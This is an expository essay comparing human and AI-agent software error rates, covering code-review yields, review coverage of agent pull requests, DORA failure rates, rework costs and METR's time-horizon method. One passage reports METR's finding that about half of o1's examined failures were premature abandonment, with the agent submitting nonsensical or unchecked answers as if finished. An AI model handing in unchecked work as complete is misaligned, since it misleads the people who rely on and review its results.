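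In a later online experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that did not check its input properly. They noticed the flaw far more often when the code made a familiar kind of attack visible. Prompting them to look again helped, but many still missed the flaw when no familiar attack was visible.

A pilot test in *A Laboratory Experiment on Using Different Financial-Incentivization Schemes in Software-Engineering Experimentation* (2022) provides some data on how often reviewers find ordinary bugs. The researchers asked a handful of people to review three short Java programs, each with three planted bugs.

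| Program | Approximate time | Planted bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and searching | 12 minutes | 4 of 9 | 5 |
| Second program | 14 minutes | 2 of 9 | 4 |
| Third program | 8 minutes | 5 of 9 | 8 |

Each total is nine because it adds up several people's attempts at the same three bugs. Participants found the bug in 11 of 27 attempts, or 41%, and raised 17 false alarms. The 41% rate is below Boehm and Basili's median but within their range. With so few attempts, a true rate of 25% or almost 60% would also fit the result. The pilot's only purpose was to choose a program for the main experiment.

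A planted-fault test also measures yield only for the kinds of fault the researchers choose. The pilot used small mechanical alterations to the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a more realistic mixture of 48 issues in 12 programs, including duplicated code, overlong methods, misleading documentation and logic errors. The mixture excludes bugs that make a program crash, because a developer would rarely submit such code for review. A reviewer might score quite differently on these two sets of faults.

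Years of programming are a poor measure of expertise in a particular piece of code. This may explain why the security experiment seems to conflict with older research on inspections, in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found. At Microsoft, knowing the files improved reviewers' feedback, and the developers hired for the security experiment had never seen the web application before.

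AI reviewers also struggle with knowledge that the code does not contain. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on sets of five Python functions, each with one planted bug. The first set contained textbook mistakes, including the booking example's error in the leap-year rule for century years. In the second set, the code was wrong only by the conventions of some field. For instance, one function called for aircraft maintenance only when two limits had both been reached, although either should have been enough. Detection rates on such bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how far a model could infer the rule from the code. Five functions are too few for an average to mean much, but the result suggests that an AI reviewer and an AI author could easily miss the same unstated requirement.

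### Large changes and fast readers

Reviewers seldom spend proportionally more time on a larger change. iSixSigma, a website on quality management, published figures for six inspections at one organisation. Four or five people inspected each piece of code, all of which had already been tested. The site gives no unit for code size, but it is probably lines.

| Size of the code | Total review hours | Size per hour | Major defects found | Major defects per 1,000 units |
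|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 1 | 15 |
| 73 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 3 | 41 |
| 116 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7 | 60 |
| 122 | 7.3 | 16.7 | 4 | 33 |
| 172 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 1 | 6 |
| 225 | 13.2 | 17.0 | 2 | 9 |

The inspectors found 40 major defects per thousand units in the four smaller pieces and only 8 in the two larger ones. If all six pieces were equally faulty before inspection, the share of defects found in the larger pieces was about a fifth of the share found in the smaller ones. That is a big assumption, and the table contains only 18 defects. The inspectors also went through the larger pieces quickly, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of speed. The same organisation found twice as many defects when it inspected untested code, presumably because there were more to find.

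NASA's data clearly support slow reading only for inspections done before 1995. Across all years, inspections within the recommended page rate found 13.8 defects on average and the others found 6.5. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a gap that could easily be due to chance, though only 23 of these later inspections kept to the recommended rate.

Even the older difference may not mean that slow reading finds more defects. Shull and Seaman calculate the page rate as pages divided by meeting length, so a team that finds many defects and stops to discuss each one will have a long meeting and a low page rate. Teams found an average of 23.6 defects in meetings of more than two hours and 7.1 in shorter ones, which fits this explanation. Slower inspections found more defects per page but took more effort per defect.

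The book *Making Software* (2010), as reported by the blog Entropic Thoughts, gives a more direct rule of thumb. In the first hour of review each day, a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes, as long as they read less than about 50 lines in that time. At that limit, 300 lines an hour, the reviewer would find 20 defects per KLOC, and the 17-line booking fix would take under four minutes. The rate recommended for programmers who review their own work is somewhat lower, at 200 lines an hour.

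In 2015 research cited by Farrag, the share of useful review comments fell as a change touched more files. Agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were typically more than twice as long as the developers' own, so a reviewer would have more to read. Most of the extra lines were in test files, which some reviewers probably skim.

### Who reviews the agents' changes

Most agent pull requests may get no human review, which would limit how many defects such review can prevent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* covers 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, nearly 23% had been reviewed only by AI systems, and only 16% had any recorded human participation.

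Review rates were much closer in repositories that had both agent and human pull requests. There, 28.9% of agent pull requests and 34.5% of human ones had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. When people review an agent's pull request, an AI reviewer has usually commented too, so human-only review accounted for 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests, against 25% of the human ones. Of the comments people left on agent pull requests, 26% were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human ones.

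If the recorded reviews were the only ones, the share of changes reviewed would matter more than the share of defects each review removes. Human review would reach only three in ten changes in either group, so if each review removed 60% of the defects in a change, human review would remove about 18% of the group's defects.

A larger study gives a more favourable picture of recent practice. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected pull requests from 2,860 repositories that used agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which was about 14%. Projects also seemed to review riskier changes more often. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests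 went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

The same researchers also looked at who took part. They averaged over projects, so that a few very large ones would not dominate, and over the whole period. This is why more changes appear as unreviewed here than in the February figures.

| People in the review of a merged pull request | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
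| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' changes receive more or less independent review than humans' depends on whether the person who ran the agent counts as the author or a reviewer. If that person counts as the author, someone independent looked at 25% of the agent changes and 48% of the human ones. If they count as a reviewer, the agent figure rises to 66%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. For catching defects, the better reading probably depends on what the person did. Someone who wrote a one-line request and then read the result carefully is close to an independent reviewer, while someone who planned the solution with the agent may miss the same problems it did.

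*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This could be because the AI-generated code had more faults, because the reviewers were more suspicious of it, or because the first corrections did not work.

Someone may have checked the code even if there is no record of a review. A maintainer can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without leaving a comment, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts such a change as unreviewed. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers went to talk to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases, which a pull request would not show. A developer using an agent may also have read and corrected the code during the session, before the pull request existed. Farrag notes that many agent pull requests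 are opened under the account of a developer who often works in the repository.

Early checking of this kind could explain some of the fast merges. In May 2025, the median agent pull request in Agarwal and colleagues' data took about 20 minutes to merge, compared with about five hours for a human one. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read only about 67 lines in 20 minutes. By early 2026, the agent median had risen to between two and three hours. That would be enough time to read most small changes, but reviewers may not have spent it reading.

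A recorded review is also weak evidence that someone read the code carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts a comment as human review even if it consists only of "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which a maintainer might write after careful reading or without opening a file.

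## What gets through, and what correcting it costs

The author, the reviewer and the testers together removed four of the five defects in the booking fix before release, and the fifth reached a guest. That is a removal yield of 80%. The consultant Capers Jones puts the American average slightly higher, at 85%.

### Defects that reach users

Jones breaks his average down by where the defects arose. The figures below are defects per function point.

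| Origin | Created | Delivered | Removed before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1.00 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Design | 1.25 | 0.19 | 85% |
| Coding | 1.75 | 0.09 | 95% |
| Documents | 0.60 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Faulty repairs | 0.40 | 0.12 | 70% |
| Total | 5.00 | 0.75 | 85% |

Coding produces more defects than any other source but leaves the fewest in the delivered program. The largest share of those that remain comes from mistakes in the requirements, probably because tests and reviewers mostly compare the code with what the team meant it to do, so they can miss code that correctly implements a wrong requirement. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified give an agent a finished task description, so they mainly test design and coding, where human teams catch most of their mistakes before delivery.

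Design and coding together leave 0.28 delivered defects per function point, or 2.8 to 5.6 per KLOC at 50 to 100 lines of code per function point.

A rough calculation from the earlier stages gives a similar result. Suppose code leaves unit test with 25 defects per KLOC and a reviewer removes 60% of them, leaving 10 at the merge. Jones estimates that function tests then find 40% of the remaining defects, regression tests (which check that old features still work) find 35% of what is left after that, and system tests find 42% of the rest. About 2.3 defects per KLOC would then reach users, which means about 4% of 17-line fixes would ship with a defect. The two results agree partly because this calculation uses Jones's own detection rates for the last three steps.

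The same model predicts that about 16% of such changes contain a defect when they are merged, before those later tests. Yet Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, confirmed a follow-up fix within 30 days for only 2.34% of human merges in popular open-source projects. The model may overestimate the defect rate for those projects, or most of the remaining defects may take longer than a month to be discovered.

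Jones's figures also vary widely around their averages. The lowest removal rate he reports is below 80% and the highest about 99%, so the share of defects that reach users varies at least twentyfold, while the number of defects created varies only about 3.5-fold. If these estimates are right, the quality of a released program depends more on how well the team checks it than on how many mistakes the programmers make.

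The removal rates are probably too high, because Jones stops counting customers' reports after 90 days. He notes that another industry group, the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, stops after 30, which gives the same software an even higher rate.

Spreadsheets give some idea of how often defects remain when only the author checks the work. In the *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili describe a 1987 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers produced 27 spreadsheets. The developers were confident that their work was accurate, but 44% of the spreadsheets contained nontrivial defects, mostly wrong formulas. Later laboratory experiments found defects in 35% to 90% of spreadsheets. Among spreadsheets already in use, the share was 21% to 26%, probably because users had corrected some of the errors. Spreadsheet developers are not necessarily professional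 programmers, so these figures are only a loose guide to how often a programmer's unreviewed work would contain defects.

### Failed deployments and unplanned repairs

Many companies track failed deployments instead of defects. A deployment puts a new version of a program into use and may contain one change or hundreds. The best-known figures come from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that has surveyed software teams for over a decade.

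The newest edition is DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which Harvey and DeBellis (2025) introduced on 23 September 2025 in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*. Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, reports that DORA announced there would be no 2026 survey. Coelho (2026), in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, discusses Google's decision to stop running the survey.

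DORA defines two rates that bear on escaped defects. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or hotfix. The survey asked roughly what percentage of changes or releases degraded the service and then needed a remedy. The rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made in response to an incident in production. For this rate, the survey asked what percentage of deployments in the last six months were unplanned and addressed a user-visible bug.

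| Rate reported | Respondents, change failure | Respondents, rework |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 2–4% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| 4–8% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 8–16% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 16–32% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| 32–64% | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| Over 64% | 5.9% | 7.3% |

DORA publishes only these bands. If answers are spread evenly within each band, the median change failure rate is about 12% and the median rework rate about 15%. The rework estimate is higher, perhaps because some failures need several repairs, or because some bugs annoy users without degrading the service enough to count as failures. Nearly one respondent in five reported that more than 32% of changes failed.

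The table is based on what people recalled about the main application they work on. Nearly 5,000 people from more than 100 countries answered between 13 June and 21 July 2025. DORA recruited most of them through blogs, email and social media, and added people from survey panels to fill gaps. People who follow a research programme on software delivery may work on better-organised teams than average, though the table suggests that their teams have problems too.

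DX, a company that sells measurements of engineering work, uses an industry benchmark of 4% for the change failure rate in its *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*. Only about one in six of DORA's respondents reported a rate that low. DX and DORA may count different things as failures, and DX's benchmark may reflect a different group of companies. The rates at many organisations in DX's data also rose or fell by as much as three percentage points, a large change relative to 4%.

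Neither rate shows how often a single change fails. More than half of DORA's respondents deployed less than once a week, so their deployments probably combined many changes. Suppose that a deployment contains ten changes, that each is equally likely to cause a failure, and that they fail independently. A 12% failure rate per deployment then corresponds to a rate p per change, where

1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup> = 0.12

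which gives p ≈ 1.3%. Anyone who compared an agent's failure rate per change with the 12% would therefore make the agent look about nine times better than it was.

The survey no longer describes unaided people either. In its chapter on adoption, DORA reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work (its summary says 95%). Users spent a median of two hours with it on their most recent working day. Most of this use did not involve autonomous agents, since 61% of respondents had never used AI that way. The 12% and 15% are best read as rates for people who write code with some help from AI.

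DORA also estimates that greater AI adoption increases instability, a score built from the change failure and rework rates. This estimate comes from a survey and depends on which other differences between teams the researchers controlled for. If it is right, the rates would have been somewhat lower without AI. However, 59% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their code, and only 10% thought AI had made it worse.

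### How much effort goes into rework

Boehm and Basili estimate that software projects spend 40% to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, which means fixing problems that the team could have found earlier and fixed more cheaply, or avoided altogether. They exclude changes that follow from learning what users want, such as when people try a prototype and ask for something different.

The estimate dates from 2001, and Boehm and Basili do not explain how they arrived at it. The definition also requires a judgement about what a team could have found earlier, which is easy to overestimate with hindsight. Boehm and Basili do offer indirect support from Cocomo II, a statistical model of what makes software projects expensive. When projects saved effort through better processes, architecture or risk management, most of the saving came from reducing avoidable rework.

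If the figure is right, a team that spends 45% of its effort on avoidable problems would need only the other 55% to produce the same software without them. The actual saving would be smaller, because preventing the problems would also take work.

Boehm and Basili report that about 80% of avoidable rework comes from 20% of the defects. The two main sources they name are requirements written in a hurry and designs that cover only the normal case. The booking program has the second problem. Its designers evidently planned for ordinary dates, and the team later had to handle 29 February, the year 2100 and guests in other time zones.

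DORA's rework rate is a newer measure, but it counts deployments rather than hours of rework. A ten-minute correction and a three-week repair each count as one unplanned deployment. The rate also excludes all rework before release.

Boehm and Basili also compare the cost of more and less dependable software over its whole life. Highly dependable software costs about 50% more per line to develop. Maintaining it costs about 15% less than developing it did, whereas maintaining undependable software costs about 50% more than developing it did. They assume that development accounts for 30% of the lifetime cost and maintenance for 70%. With the development cost of undependable software set at 1, the weighted costs are:

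undependable: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35

dependable: 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × (1.5 × 0.85) = 1.34

Dependable and undependable versions of a program cost almost the same to own, before counting any losses to users. For a commercial billing system, where defects also lose the owner sales, take up staff time and lead to lawsuits, Boehm and Basili estimate that the undependable version would be about three times as expensive to own. For a short-lived program with little at stake, the extra care may not pay for itself.

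### Whether late repairs cost more

Programmers often hear that defects found later cost far more to fix. Boehm wrote in 1987 that fixing a problem after delivery costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design. The cost might rise because a later fix takes more work. If a reviewer had noticed the time-zone defect in the booking fix, the programmer could have corrected it while the code was fresh in her mind. After release, a guest has to report the problem, someone has to reproduce it and trace it to the right lines, and the team has to test and deploy a new version. Staff may also have to correct the affected bookings.

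By 2001 Boehm himself had weakened the claim. He and Basili wrote that the difference is "often" a hundredfold, but closer to fivefold for small, noncritical systems. Good architecture can also reduce it considerably in large critical systems, such as their million-line example, by keeping most repairs within one small module.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested the general rule that issues take more effort to resolve the longer they stay in a project. They used data from 171 software projects around the world between 2006 and 2014, and believed theirs was the largest study of the question at the time. They found that resolving an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than resolving it soon after it was introduced. They concluded that the effect of delay is not constant across projects and that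 a new process for finding defects earlier has no guaranteed return.

This is strong evidence against a universal multiplier, but it does not rule out large increases in some projects. The study also measured the effort of resolving issues, which excludes the harm a defect does to users before it is fixed. A booking program that turns guests away for a month could lose a business far more money than the repair costs.

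When late repairs do take longer, it may be because the defects that last longest were harder to fix from the start, not because of the delay. This may also explain the PSP's sevenfold gap between code review and unit test.

How a team works can matter more than timing. Boehm and Basili report that NASA projects using Cleanroom, a strict development method, needed more than an hour for only 5% of their fixes, compared with over 60% under the standard process.

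The claim holds best where each round of testing takes a lot of effort. In *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*, Nichols, McHale and colleagues (2018) studied the same 35 industrial projects that the injection rates for avionics, business intelligence and design automation came from. All three companies used static analysis tools, which scan code for likely faults without running it. The tools reduced total development effort in two companies. In the third, total effort rose, but removing defects took less effort than it would have in system test.

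Nichols and colleagues advise using the tools before system tests that need expensive equipment. For other system tests, they see advantages in waiting until afterwards, because developers who have a tool's report may put less effort into their own checks. Waiting to run a cheap tool would make little sense if every defect became much more expensive to fix over time.

Teams also differ greatly in how quickly they can repair live software. In DORA's survey, 21% of respondents said they generally restored service within an hour of a failed change, and 57% within a day. About 15% needed more than a week. These figures measure elapsed time, not working hours, but a team that can replace a faulty version within an hour has much less reason to fear an escaped defect.

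A team can judge whether an early check saves time without relying on a general multiplier. At 200 lines an hour, reading the 17-line booking fix takes about five minutes. If such changes contain 0.43 defects on average and the reviewer finds 60% of them, each reading finds 0.26 defects, or one for every 20 minutes or so of reading. The review then saves time if repairing a defect later would take at least 20 minutes longer than repairing it immediately. Many repairs after release probably do, since they also need a new deployment. If defects were a tenth as common, the later repair would have to take more than three hours longer.

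### Repairs that are themselves wrong

A repair can fail to remove the old defect or introduce a new one. Jones calls these new defects "bad fixes". In his worked examples, he assumes that 7% of repairs create a bad fix in an ordinary project and 3.5% do in a project with formal inspections and a disciplined team.

His table of averages implies a slightly higher rate of about 9%, or one new defect for every eleven repairs. Teams remove 4.25 of the 5.00 defects per function point before delivery, and their repairs create 0.40 new ones.

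Faulty repairs are also harder to catch. Teams find only 70% of them before delivery, compared with 95% of coding defects. As a result, faulty repairs make up 8% of the defects created but 16% of those delivered. Teams may miss more of them because many repairs happen late, when fewer checks remain.

The effect on the total number of repairs is easy to calculate. Let b be the share of fixes that are faulty, and suppose that each faulty fix needs one further fix, which is just as likely to be faulty. Each original defect then needs, on average,

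1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 / (1 − b)

fixes. At Jones's 7%, 100 defects need about 108 fixes. At 25% they need 133, and at 50% they need 200. The formula assumes that someone eventually finds every faulty fix, so it gives the work needed to finish the job properly, which may be more than anyone actually does.

At Jones's rates, faulty fixes add less than a tenth to the number of repairs. AI agents' faulty fixes could add much more. In the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, 12 models recovered only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrective revisions. If every revision had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 8%, and correcting a failure would take more than 12 revisions on average. The assumption is unrealistic, since some models probably couldn't have fixed certain failures in any number of tries, and the average includes weak models. Still, the estimate shows how quickly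 the number of revisions grows when most corrections fail.

Measuring b in a real project is difficult because someone has to decide what caused each defect. Leszak, Perry and Stoll, in *Classification and evaluation of defects in a project retrospective*, analysed defects in a Lucent network product of about 900,000 lines. About 180 people had worked on the release for 19 months. Analysts could choose from several human causes, including "introduced with other repair", individual mistakes and poor communication. They often disagreed about a defect's cause, although informal checks led them to correct some inconsistencies.

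The project also shows why counts of repairs understate the work involved. Leszak and colleagues recorded the effort of reproducing, investigating and repairing each defect, on a scale from negligible to more than a month. They left out retesting, which they describe as a significant part of rework. If a fix is faulty, the team has to retest twice. Developers also sometimes left the faulty component as it was and worked around it elsewhere, so a defect recorded as fixed could still be in the program.

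### Who corrects human mistakes

Three studies from before the spread of coding agents, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, suggest that programmers correct about half of their own faults. Zhu and Godfrey (2021) found that the original author fixed 55.7% of bugs confined to a single statement. Keller and colleagues (2023) put the share at 46% for 8,033 bugs detected by fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Tan and colleagues (2022) found that about half of the fixes for technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later work harder, were made by the developer who introduced it. In an earlier study by Tan and colleagues, developers said they made such fixes mainly because they felt responsible for their own code.

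The three shares are close, but none of these samples represents bugs in general. Single-statement bugs are small, and fuzzers are best at finding inputs that make a program crash. Bugs caused by misunderstanding what customers want might go back to the author more often or less often.

A programmer who repairs someone else's code first has to understand it, which takes time and may raise the risk of a faulty fix. Research on code ownership offers some support for this. Bird and colleagues (2011) studied the compiled files that make up Windows and found that failures correlated more strongly with the number of people who had made only minor contributions to a file than with its size, complexity or amount of change. In open-source projects, Foucault and colleagues (2015) found that ownership added little to what other measures predicted. Neither result proves that outsiders cause the failures,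 since troublesome code may attract more people.

A fair measure of the time spent on human mistakes therefore has to include other people's time. If a comparison counts the hours that developers spend repairing an agent's work, it should also count the hours that a human author's colleagues spend repairing about half of her faults.

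## How often skilled people fail the tasks used to test agents

The human error rates given so far come from people's own projects or from training exercises, which no agent attempted. Some tests of agents allow a more direct comparison, because skilled professionals attempt the same tasks as the agents, and the same program scores both. People often fail these tests. On METR's main set of software tasks, only about 62% of human attempts counted as successes.

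### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR compares agents with people on 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single steps that take people between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password.

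To set the length of a task, METR times several people on it, discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). An agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log h − log t)</sup>)

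Here p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, t is the length of the task, and β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, since the exponent is zero and p is 1/2 when t equals h. The values of h and β are those that best fit the agent's results.

OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models when the paper came out, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the models' horizons were four to six times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours.

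The method treats human and agent failures differently. Suppose five people attempt a task. One finishes in one hour, another finishes in four, and three give up after five hours. METR would rate it as a two-hour task, and the three failures would not affect that rating. If an agent fails the same task three times in five, all three failures lower its time horizon.

### How often the people failed

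METR's contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR used its own employees for the SWAA tasks.

| Tasks | Human attempts | Successes | Share |
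|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | about 460 | 286 | 62% |
| HCAST and RE-Bench together | 558 | 286 | 51% |
| SWAA | 249 | 236 | 95% |

The first row comes from the paper's appendix and the second from its main text, which pools the two collections. Both rows have the same number of successes, so the roughly 98 additional attempts in the second are probably those on RE-Bench. METR set no pass mark for people on RE-Bench, but gave them eight hours and told them to score as high as they could. The average human score then became the pass mark for agents. Roughly half of the human attempts would fall below that mark by construction, which makes the 62% the more useful figure.

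The other 38% includes attempts that METR rejected for reasons other than mistakes, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Kwa and colleagues do not state how many there were.

People succeeded less often on longer tasks, and their success rate on the longest ones was often below 50%. A logistic curve fitted to the human attempts gives a success rate of about 74% for 15-minute tasks, 57% for one-hour tasks and 22% for 16-hour tasks.

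The 13 failures on the SWAA tasks are more surprising, because each task took only seconds and the employees had relevant expertise. METR (2026) mentions research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, but the failure rate on SWAA was about 5%. Some questions may have been ambiguous, or people may have hurried because of the timer. Several models from 2024, including o1, had average success rates of 98% to 100% on the same tasks, so they were already slightly more reliable than people on tasks this short.

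On HCAST, o3 had an average success rate of 65%, close to the 62% for humans, but these figures are harder to compare because each agent attempted every task about equally often, while people attempted some tasks more than others and some not at all. If people tended to avoid the tasks that looked hardest, the human figure is too high.

### How the choice of tasks affects the comparison

METR had at least one person complete each task to confirm that it was possible. Some of them were METR staff working under looser conditions, and the table excludes their attempts. The check is sensible because a task that nobody can do may be broken. But it also excludes any task that agents can do and people can't, while allowing any number of tasks that only people can do.

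METR's staff wrote 71 SWAA tasks without looking at how models performed, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed. If the 249 attempts cover only the 66 remaining tasks, including the dropped ones would raise the human failure rate from 5.2% to at least 8.6%. Three or four people attempted each task, so the five dropped tasks had at most 20 attempts and at least ten failures, which brings the total to at least 23 failures in at most 269 attempts.

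Another kind of selection works against the agents. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that its developers mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but might be able to do within one or two years. Older models will look weak on such tasks. The size of either effect is unknown, so it is unclear whether the overall bias favours people or agents on the longer tasks. On the SWAA tasks, the selection clearly favours people.

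### A human time horizon of an hour and a half

METR can calculate a time horizon for humans by fitting the same curve to their results. It paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a horizon of around eight hours, but the result was only about 1.5 hours. Taken literally, this means o3 already had a longer time horizon than the professionals.

Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low. Contractors could earn more by making a quick guess or giving up early and moving on to a task that suited them better. Some lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. Based on the recordings, Kwa and colleagues judged that a substantial fraction of human failures had causes that don't apply to models, but give no count.

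The point about pay is convincing, because an employee can't normally drop a difficult assignment after half an hour and choose another. The point about expertise is weaker, since programmers at work also get tasks they don't know how to do. A human baseline that leaves out such failures describes a well-matched expert rather than a typical professional. The right figure for a motivated person is probably above 1.5 hours, but the data don't show how far above.

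A programmer who says she can't fix the booking program, rather than submitting a wrong answer, has wasted some time but added no defect to it. METR counts both giving up and submitting a wrong answer as failures in its success rates. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1 and classed 16 as premature abandonment, meaning that the agent submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer, which a reviewer would still have had to catch.

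Leaving out human failures can also lower the agents' scores. If slower people give up, a task's length is based only on the faster people's times, so the task appears shorter than it is and an agent gets too little credit for completing it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

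Random variation in the human times, by contrast, inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Many of the longest recorded times will be long partly because the people who did the tasks happened to be slow. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would reduce the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. If both corrections were right and could simply be multiplied, they would leave between 90% and 103% of the original horizon. This doesn't make the original figure reliable, because each correction is very uncertain.

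### Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers

The people whose times set the task lengths had never worked with the code before. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues took several real issues from one of METR's repositories and compared how long maintainers and contractors took to resolve them. Maintainers then scored the contractors' solutions as if reviewing pull requests.

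| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The maintainers could merge a solution that scored 0.75 or more. The submission that scored 0.25 needed minor changes first, so one of the four failed on the first pass. Four submissions are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

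The differences in time are large enough to matter even in such a small sample. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten Python files. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques. The models of the time could use those tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. Their success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

If the same ratios held elsewhere, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. On such a task, an agent with a two-hour horizon would replace much less than two hours of a maintainer's time. The ratios are probably smaller for tasks that need little background knowledge, and METR tries to choose such tasks for its main test.

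There is a similar gap in SWE-bench Verified. The people who labelled its tasks estimated how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had contractors do four of the tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But two tasks labelled as taking one to four hours took between two and three hours. Familiarity with the code may save the most time on small fixes, where finding the right place to make a change can take longer than making it.

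### Measuring agents against the human curve

Time horizons use human performance only to set the length of each task. The threshold is 50% whether people nearly always complete tasks of that length or usually fail them. A proposed alternative, which can be called the human-relative horizon, is the task length up to which an agent succeeds more often than people do.

This horizon is the point where the agent's logistic curve crosses the human one. Two logistic curves have the same height when their exponents are equal. With A for the agent and H for the human, this gives

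β<sub>A</sub>(log h<sub>A</sub> − log t) = β<sub>H</sub>(log h<sub>H</sub> − log t)

and solving for t gives

log t = (β<sub>A</sub> log h<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>H</sub> log h<sub>H</sub>) / (β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>H</sub>)

With base-2 logarithms, the human curve has a slope of about 0.38 and a horizon of 98 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a slope of 0.58 and a horizon of 137 minutes. The two curves cross at 269 minutes, calculated from the unrounded values, so GPT-5 succeeds more often than METR's contractors on tasks of up to about four and a half hours and less often on longer ones.

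For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the same calculation puts the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The model's slope is about 0.40, so close to the human slope that the difference between them, the denominator, is only about 0.02. If that difference were 0.04 and the numerator stayed the same, the crossing would fall to roughly 490,000 minutes, or about eleven months. The human slope is far too uncertain to distinguish between these two cases.

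The result also depends on how well people would do with better incentives. The fitted human curve gives a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If properly motivated people would succeed on 50% of tasks that long, and perform the same as before on one-minute tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would be ahead of them only on tasks of up to 36 minutes. The ranking of the models would also change. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same month, crosses the original human curve at 440 minutes, a billionth of the task length at which Opus 4.5 does. It crosses the stronger human curve at 39 minutes, slightly later than Opus 4.5.

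The curves themselves are less dramatic. The next table gives the success rates they predict, calculated from rounded values.

| Task length | METR's contractors | Assumed stronger people | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 82% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 74% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 63% | 39% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 56% | 26% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 16% | 33% |

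Opus 4.5 succeeds more often than the contractors at every length in the table, but less often than the assumed stronger people from one hour upwards. These rates are a better summary than the crossing point, which can fall outside the range of lengths that METR tested and can become extremely large when two curves are nearly parallel. The comparison also depends heavily on the human baseline. At eight hours, the assumption about motivation changes the human success rate by 27 percentage points, more than the difference between the two models.

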